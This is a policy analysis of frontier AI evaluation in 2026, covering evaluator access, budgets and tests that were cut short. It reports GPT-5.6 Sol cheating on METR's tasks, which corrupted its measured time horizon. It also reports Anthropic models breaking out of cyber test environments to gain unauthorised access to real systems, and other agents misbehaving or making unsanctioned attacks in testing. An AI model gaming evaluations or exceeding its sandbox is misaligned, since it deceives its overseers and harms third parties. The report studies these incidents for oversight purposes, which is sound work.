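The waits in the table do not show when METR ran its tests. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, before Anthropic announced the model, but didn't add the result until May. It published GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result on release day, so it must have had earlier access, because the process takes at least one to two weeks.

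Whether METR tests a model before or after release affects who knows about a danger and when. If METR tests the model before release, the developer may learn the result weeks before the public does and can still add safeguards. If testing starts after release, the developer has to decide whether to release the model without the result. The table could show the same wait in both cases.

METR also publishes evaluations that don't include a time horizon, such as its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave METR access to the model over ten business days, half the time the EU Code treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. METR published a summary when the model came out on 22 September 2026, so the evaluation must have started by 8 September.

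METR used that time to study whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It ran five tasks, compared with more than 100 in its time-horizon set. One was a limited version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR (2026) calls the evaluation preliminary and says it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model was aligned.

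Using so few tasks can be sensible when time is short. A full time-horizon evaluation would have taken most or all of the ten days, and METR already considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But with so few tasks, readers can't easily compare Opus 5.5 with the models in the table.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on several public models together in its capability update for the fourth quarter. Grouping models could save work on analysis and writing. But if METR publishes these updates every three months, a model released just after one could wait three months for the next.

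### How the UK institute chooses models and risks

AISI initially focused on the most capable general models, but its remit was broader. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, also includes highly capable narrow models that could cause harm in a particular field.

AISI still works on narrow models. In October 2026 it published a study of whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing some of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. Another study tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. An evaluator that selected models only by training compute would probably miss such tools, because they usually take much less compute to train than a leading language model.

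AISI divided its evaluations in 2024 into four areas:

- **misuse**, mainly for chemical, biological and cyber attacks
- **societal impacts**, such as manipulation and harmful advice
- **autonomous systems** that might act with little human oversight
- **safeguards**, and how easily an attacker could get around them.

It had already widened the societal work to include criminal misuse and social destabilisation. Each added area needs its own specialists and tests, so a wider remit leaves less time for each area unless the team grows.

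In October 2024, the AI Security Institute described three tiers for deciding how deeply to test each model. It called them a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so they are better evidence of how it wanted to test models than of how it tested each one.

| Tier | What makes it due | Main methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A need to spot possible concerns quickly | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
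| Standard | Light tests suggest a relevant improvement on the best earlier models | Manual elicitation, new attack methods, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | A large jump in capability, or worrying results from standard tests | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

If the elevated tier took four weeks, testing a model in all three tiers in turn would take six to eight weeks, longer than even the 30 days that the American government's voluntary framework allows. AISI could start the elevated tests early for a model it expected to be much more capable, but it would risk spending weeks of expert time on unnecessary tests.

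AISI decides whether to run standard tests on a model by comparing it with the best earlier ones. This saves work when a new model is only as good as one AISI has already tested in depth, but it has the usual weakness of comparisons with a reference model. AISI acknowledged that it did not know how well results from one tier could replace those from a higher tier, or when the lighter tests would miss something.

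Expert red-teaming has gaps too, because it usually covers fewer areas than automated tests and the experts typically try each scenario only once. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, a single attempt has an 80% chance of missing that ability. An evaluator with expert time left over might therefore learn more by repeating a few important scenarios than by adding new ones.

AISI also runs its automated tests periodically on public models to establish baselines for judging whether a new model is better than earlier ones. However, a model that gets careful elicitation may look better than one that AISI tested quickly. To save computing power, AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable.

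AISI's latest guidance, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, suggests that testing should begin earlier. In it, AISI warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The guidance is aimed at developers, and AISI does not intend to impose requirements on them.

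If AISI is right about this, a month of testing just before release may start too late for some dangers. One of the triggers for testing it suggested in 2024, a model beating the previous best, could be met during training. Testing then would give evaluators more time, but the model would be unfinished, so they might have to repeat some of the work. They would also need access to models that a developer may never release.

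### What AISI published in 2026

AISI's 2026 reports on individual models are mostly about cybersecurity. Its blog has posts on the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights. A fourth post covers GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. None of that year's posts is about the biology capabilities of an individual language model.

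AISI may still be testing for biological risks, since biology results can be too sensitive to publish. In May 2024 it reported testing leading models for chemical and biological capabilities as well as cyber ones. Judging AISI's evaluations by its blog would probably lead an outsider to overestimate the share of its time spent on cyber.

In a cyber study, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

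Suppose a closed model comes out with a dangerous cyber ability. Going by the newer figures, an open-weight model will be able to do something similar four to seven months later. If AISI takes two months to test the closed model and publish the result, that leaves two to five months to prepare. This is a good reason to test the best closed models first, even if open-weight models are harder to control, but it becomes weaker if the gap keeps shrinking.

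The gap also applies only to cyber. A narrow biology model might not have a closed predecessor that would have given evaluators a warning, so they can't assume the same gap in biology.

### The American centre's budget and output

The American centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has a small budget for its task. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that the centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

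A bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

The centre may need more than money to expand. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more at private companies. He wants specialists to come for limited "tours of duty". That might attract people who don't want a government career, but the centre would have to train new staff and arrange their security access more often.

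The centre's output looks large for its budget. At $10 million a year, it would have received about $17.5 million in the 21 months from its first agreements with developers to May 2026. If it had spent all of it on the roughly 40 evaluations it had completed by then, each would have cost about $440,000.

At METR's 2024 limit of $2 million per evaluation, the same money would pay for fewer than nine. Most of the American evaluations must therefore have been much cheaper than that, or other organisations must have covered part of the cost. For example, developers may have provided free computing power, and other agencies may have lent staff. The count could also include evaluations from before August 2024, which would change the average.

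In November the Associated Press put the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of that of its UK counterpart, AISI, which implies that AISI has about $80 million a year. The American centre would have about a quarter of AISI's budget if Congress approved $20 million, and more than AISI if it approved $100 million.

The comparison overstates the difference in testing capacity because AISI also funds work other than testing new models, including grants to outside researchers. One grant programme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million by February 2026, some of it from partners. AISI's technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, but that figure is too old to show how many it can assign to a new model now.

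The government hired a director for the American centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money.

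Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It has continued to publish other work. In October it joined two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents, and drew on its experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Britain's AISI had already published an assessment of Kimi K3 in July that it carried out jointly with the centre.

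The missing reports make other evaluators more likely to duplicate work. METR or AISI may spend weeks testing a model for cyber risk without knowing that the American centre has already done so. Government institutes could avoid this by exchanging results privately, but independent evaluators might not be included.

### When Washington goes first

An evaluator can give a model top priority for testing and still not receive it. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI said that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when the model was released. AISI also said that it was in daily contact with companies including Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test their models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter.

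Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and followed the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions by publication.

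METR, a private American organisation, had already been given ten business days with Opus 5.5. If Politico's account is right, AISI didn't get the model before release, despite its agreement with the company and its expertise in national security. The evaluator's nationality seems to have mattered more than which team was best placed to test a particular risk.

A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, unless AISI received those models after the Americans had finished. In August, The Indian Express reported that AISI had tested versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that weren't available to the public. AISI also published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report.

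Even a temporary hold can use up most of the time before release. Suppose a developer provides a model 30 days before release and the US review takes 20 working days, or 28 calendar days. If AISI has to wait for it to finish, it has two days left, too few for even its light tier. If the US review takes two weeks, AISI has 16 days and can probably complete its light tests and perhaps some standard ones. If both teams start together, AISI has the full 30 days.

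A strict order also makes the second evaluator depend on the first one's capacity. If the American centre handles the review, AISI's larger team might have to wait for a team with an eighth of its budget. Other US agencies could help speed up the review, but neither government has published how long these reviews take.

The US government has reasons to want to review models first. A review might reveal a weakness in American systems that the government wants to fix before telling anyone else, or the government might decide that a model is too sensitive to share. These reasons would apply more strongly to some models than others, but the official described a policy for all of them.

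AISI regained at least some access in October. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that he did not name the others. He credited the access to several weeks of talks with the US government and developers, some held at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting in Scotland.

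Accounts differ on how much access AISI had lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the US. Politico described a request to hold models until a US review, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests for security reasons and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most work only at the end of September. A gap in AISI's published results from that period could therefore be due to lost access, the pause or both.

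The arrangement could change again because AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with companies, almost all of them American. Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome is.

An institute in this position has to plan for models arriving late or not at all. It could keep a second choice ready, such as a recent open-weight model that its staff can download without permission. It could also prepare tests that work on any model, so that a late arrival causes less delay. Both would use specialists' time better than leaving them idle until a developer sends the first choice.

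### Joint testing between institutes

The UK and US agreed in April 2024 that their AI safety institutes would test models jointly and share research, staff and model access. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December. Their 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The institutes didn't need the developer's permission to test Kimi K3 because its weights are public.

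Joint testing saves work only if the partners divide it. Suppose two institutes each need eight staff-weeks to test a model for cyber risk and eight to test it for biological risk. If both institutes run both tests, the work takes 32 staff-weeks. Assigning one test to each institute reduces that to 16, or 20 if each also spends two staff-weeks on coordination.

Dividing the tests between two institutes removes an independent check. If the biology team uses a poor scaffold and misses an ability, the other institute has no result of its own to compare. Each institute could repeat a few of the other's most important tests to keep some of that protection. They would also need to agree beforehand on what they can share, since classified results might stay with the country that produced them.

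AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a wider network that now works on common methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network ran a joint exercise in 2025 on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice.

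Shared methods make it easier for one institute to trust another's results, but they don't give members access to unreleased models, and the members have very different resources. AISI has also made separate agreements with Australia's institute in May 2026 and with Germany in June. Germany isn't listed as a member in its own right.

The EU may become a more important tester because it has legal powers that AISI lacks. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission's AI Office would need people and equipment to use this power on more than a few models. It already has to read the assessments that developers submit under the EU Code, which could take up much of the time of the specialists needed for evaluations.

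### Tests and refusals that stay private

AISI had not published a post about Claude Opus 5.5 by 26 October 2026. Without Politico's anonymous sources, outsiders could not have known whether AISI had asked for the model and failed to get it, chosen to test something else, or tested it and kept the results private. Evaluators rarely announce that a developer has refused them a model, perhaps partly because they want access to the next one.

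Successful tests can stay private too. The public learned that AISI had non-public versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because their agents misbehaved during testing and AISI reported the incident. If the tests had gone smoothly, AISI might never have mentioned those versions. A list of published evaluations therefore gives only the minimum number of models an evaluator has tested.

Published results may also leave out the evidence behind them. For its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it struggled to describe some of the removed material without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret.

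This is still much better than an unexplained gap, because readers know which conclusions they can't check. AISI and the American centre could do something similar without publishing sensitive results. For each model they request, they could record the dates of the request, the developer's answer, the first access and the end of testing, then publish yearly totals that don't name the models. If an institute requested 20 models, received 12 and finished testing eight before release, outsiders would know that it failed to get eight and ran out of time on four. More staff might help it finish those four, but getting the other eight would require better agreements or a legal right to access.

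## Cases in which planned testing was cut short, halted or postponed

Evaluators and developers rarely announce that they have dropped a test, so the documented cases come mostly from press reports, the limitations that evaluators list in their own results, and companies' accounts of incidents. How much a missing test matters depends partly on whether a bad result could have changed the decision to release the model. It matters much less if the developer had already added the safeguards that a bad result would require.

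### Shorter testing at OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models externally, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week. Testers found some of GPT-4's risks only after two months, TechBriefly reports, so a test lasting a few days could have missed them.

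The comparison may exaggerate the change. People testing GPT-4 probably had to build many tests that their successors could reuse.

OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by training its models further on custom data (fine-tuning) and bringing in outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gave no such result for newer models. Evidence was therefore missing on how capable the newer models could become if someone fine-tuned them.

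Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automation had saved time and that no standard required fine-tuning. Automation is a weaker defence for skipping fine-tuning and expert review, because both still depend on people.

The critics also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training ended. OpenAI answered that these were almost identical to the final models. It has since described providing early checkpoints as part of its normal support for outside testers. For GPT-5, it gave testers checkpoints, some of its own results, and versions with fewer safeguards. Testing a checkpoint lets evaluators start earlier, and they can repeat a few important tasks on the final version to see whether the results still hold.

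### What outside evaluators left out

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR tested o3 before its release and called the time it had "relatively short". METR used only simple scaffolds and expected that more elicitation would raise the scores. The Decoder reports that the evaluation lasted three weeks, so at least one outside tester had more than a few days. Three weeks would be enough for METR's current time-horizon process, but apparently left little time to try better scaffolds.

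OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided, based on the company's own evaluations, that o3 and o4-mini were below the High level in all three risk areas that OpenAI tracks. The elicitation missing from METR's testing therefore weakened an outside check on the decision more than the decision itself. However, if OpenAI's staff were as rushed as the Financial Times reported, both the outside check and the decision were weak.

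Evaluators also limit their testing when they have no release date to meet. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent about one working day on elicitation for each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It allowed two versions of DeepSeek-R1 eight million tokens per run and the other models two million. METR thought that one of these, Qwen2.5-72B, might do substantially better with more tokens, but the service that ran it was too unreliable. The models were already public, so no result could have affected their release, but a low estimate could still have misled people deciding how to prepare for them.

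More recent examples appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's summaries of the capability tests by SecureBio, Irregular and AISI mention some of the gaps, but not how many days each evaluator had.

Irregular ran 197 of its FrontierCyber challenges on Sol, compared with 205 on GPT-5.5, because some of the required devices were unavailable. Sol solved no Elite challenges, but it attempted only nine. If those nine were a random sample, Sol might still be able to solve up to 28% of similar challenges, at the 95% confidence level. If Sol had attempted twelve, as GPT-5.5 did, and solved none, the limit would be 22%.

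OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because it had trouble adapting the rest to its systems. A model that scored 60% on those 34 could score anywhere from 51% to 66% on all 40. The omission probably did not affect the release, because OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to judge whether a model has reached the High level in cybersecurity, and it already treated all three models as High.

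OpenAI also chose to skip some tests. To rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, it gave Sol a demanding test in which the model spent several days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol didn't produce a complete working attack. OpenAI then ruled out the Critical level for Terra and Luna too, because they had done worse than Sol on simpler tests. This avoided running the long test two more times, but a mistake in testing Sol would affect the decision on all three models.

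In biology, OpenAI treated the models as High as a precaution, without waiting for conclusive evidence. The models scored above the warning mark on three of the four tests for that level, although two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Such studies could show that the safeguards for the High level were unnecessary, but not that OpenAI had released a High model without them. A laboratory study of beginners would not settle whether the models reached the Critical level, which OpenAI ruled out using separate tests.

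### Three time horizons for one model

METR could run its usual tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried three ways of scoring the model's cheating, and the result depended mainly on which one it used.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
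| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | |

Sol's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours under one scoring rule and 270 hours under another, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that equals a year and a half of progress. Under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

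There are problems with all three ways of scoring a run in which the model took a shortcut. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task without the shortcut, when it may just have found the shortcut first. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out seems fairer, but METR then had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits.

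With more time, METR could have reviewed the runs further. If reviewers had flagged 100 of about 1,000 runs, and two people had each spent half an hour on every flagged run, the review would have taken 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. They could have established which runs involved cheating, but not what the model would have done had it not cheated. For that, METR would have to fix the flaws in the tasks and run them again, perhaps with different instructions, since it thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

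Even honest runs might have given a figure above 16 hours, where METR doesn't trust its current tasks and would need new ones. If METR paid three people to attempt each of 20 new 40-hour tasks, the attempts would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. New tasks would help with later models, but METR could hardly have built them before Sol's release.

METR instead settled for a weaker conclusion, that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This option took the least time, but it relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores, so it was less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

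It also left OpenAI without an outside measurement for part of its decision, which was whether Sol had reached the lower High level. OpenAI concluded that it had not, using a set of tests that it had just revised to replace one that was becoming too easy and another that contained unsolvable problems. A reliable time horizon near 270 hours might have made OpenAI reconsider, but METR could not provide a reliable measurement.

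Whether more review is worthwhile depends on the threshold. If it were four hours, Sol would be above it under all three rules, and further work on the scoring would be unnecessary. If it were 80 hours, Sol would be clearly below it under METR's usual rule, above it if cheating counted as success, and possibly on either side if the runs with cheating were left out. An evaluator should spend scarce reviewing time on cases like the second.

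### Halts after incidents during testing

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had reached the internet during cyber evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest incidents occurred in April. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly and that the models had been running without the monitoring and filters Anthropic uses for public releases. AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August, in a test where it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

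Anthropic had models to test and people to do the testing, but no environment it could trust to contain the models. It restarted its own evaluations after a short break. Outside evaluations of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks" and had resumed by 31 August, according to Reuters. Gizmodo understood the same announcement to give no end date, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* agrees with Reuters.

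The halt to outside testing could have lasted up to 39 days. If cyber ability doubles every four months, it would grow by about 25% in that time, making an evaluator's last result noticeably out of date. However, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That may have limited how much more capable the models became while nobody outside could test them for cyber risk.

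From early April, Anthropic also moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said this work took precedence over research where necessary. Product engineers can help with security, which was what ran short in July. They would be less useful if the shortage were of biologists or people experienced in elicitation. Moving them didn't prevent the incidents, though the faulty environment belonged to another company.

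Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. A broader pause in September included evaluations. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, with "tool use" defined broadly. This would rule out most realistic tests of cyber attacks and autonomous research, which need tools, but written questions about biology could presumably continue.

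Halting training and use along with testing means losing a lot of evidence, but it also reduces the need for that evidence. The last results stay relevant for longer because the developer isn't making its models more capable or giving them to more people, as it might if it stopped only the tests. A late test then mainly delays the developer's own work.

### American guidance on restarting

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies wrote them especially for highly capable, unreleased AI agents with reduced safeguards. Evaluators often test agents like these for dangerous capabilities.

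The practices deal with what the agencies call an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits set by its operator. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking count as instructed. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become an incident.

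Before starting or resuming an evaluation, an organisation should assess the risks and go ahead only if its senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs, as National Law Review explains, so an evaluator doesn't need approval for each attempt at a task.

The agencies recommend that, after an incident, the organisation shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. A single incident could therefore stop several evaluations at once, especially if they share an environment. The agencies also recommend using each environment only once where possible. This takes more work to set up, but it may help an evaluator show that a fault in one test didn't affect the others.

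National Law Review lists the steps to take before a restart:

1. Rebuild the system from copies that staff have checked.
2. Fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited.
3. Check that monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work.
4. Confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

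If these steps took two weeks of a 30-day testing window, an evaluator would have 16 days left, just enough for a two-week time-horizon evaluation with no further restarts. Evaluators could save some of this time by keeping clean copies ready and practising a restart between evaluations.

The practices cover whether a test is safe to run. A developer's leaders could properly decide that it isn't, and then release the model without the result. To prevent this, the developer's own policy has to state what happens to a release when a required test is halted.

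### Which adjustments left the decision exposed

The table compares the adjustments by whether a bad result from the missing work could still have changed the release decision.

| Adjustment | Case | Evidence lost | Could it have changed the release decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | OpenAI reportedly fine-tuned only older models for misuse tests | What newer models could do after further training | Yes |
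| Less elicitation | METR used simple scaffolds for o3 | What o3 could do with better ones | Yes, by challenging OpenAI's own results |
| Fewer tasks | OpenAI ran 34 of 40 CVE-Bench challenges | Results on six challenges | Probably not, as OpenAI already treated the models as High |
| Weaker conclusion | METR gave no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | An independent measurement | Yes |
| Precautionary safeguards | OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology | Confirmation from further laboratory studies | Only by relaxing the safeguards for the High level |
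| Later completion | Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations for several weeks | Up-to-date outside results | Yes, for any model released before testing resumed |
| Wider pause | OpenAI also stopped training and use with tools | Results of tests that need tools | Not while the affected models stayed unreleased |

Borrowing staff is hard to place in the table because it affects how soon a test can finish. The decision still depends on completing the test, and the borrowed staff must postpone their usual work.

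Delaying a release would let an evaluator finish the test while the result can still change the release decision. There is no public evidence that a developer in any of these cases delayed a release solely for that purpose. The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI were responses to incidents.

Precautionary safeguards may be easier for a company to accept than a delay. The developer can release the model on time with the protections that a bad result would require, then relax them if the late result is reassuring. The burden of a late test then falls on the developer and its users, who face extra restrictions until the result arrives. This approach doesn't work if the developer publishes the weights, because other people can then remove the safeguards. It also doesn't work for a model that might be at OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development, so the developer would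 have to pause development or build the safeguards before it had the result.
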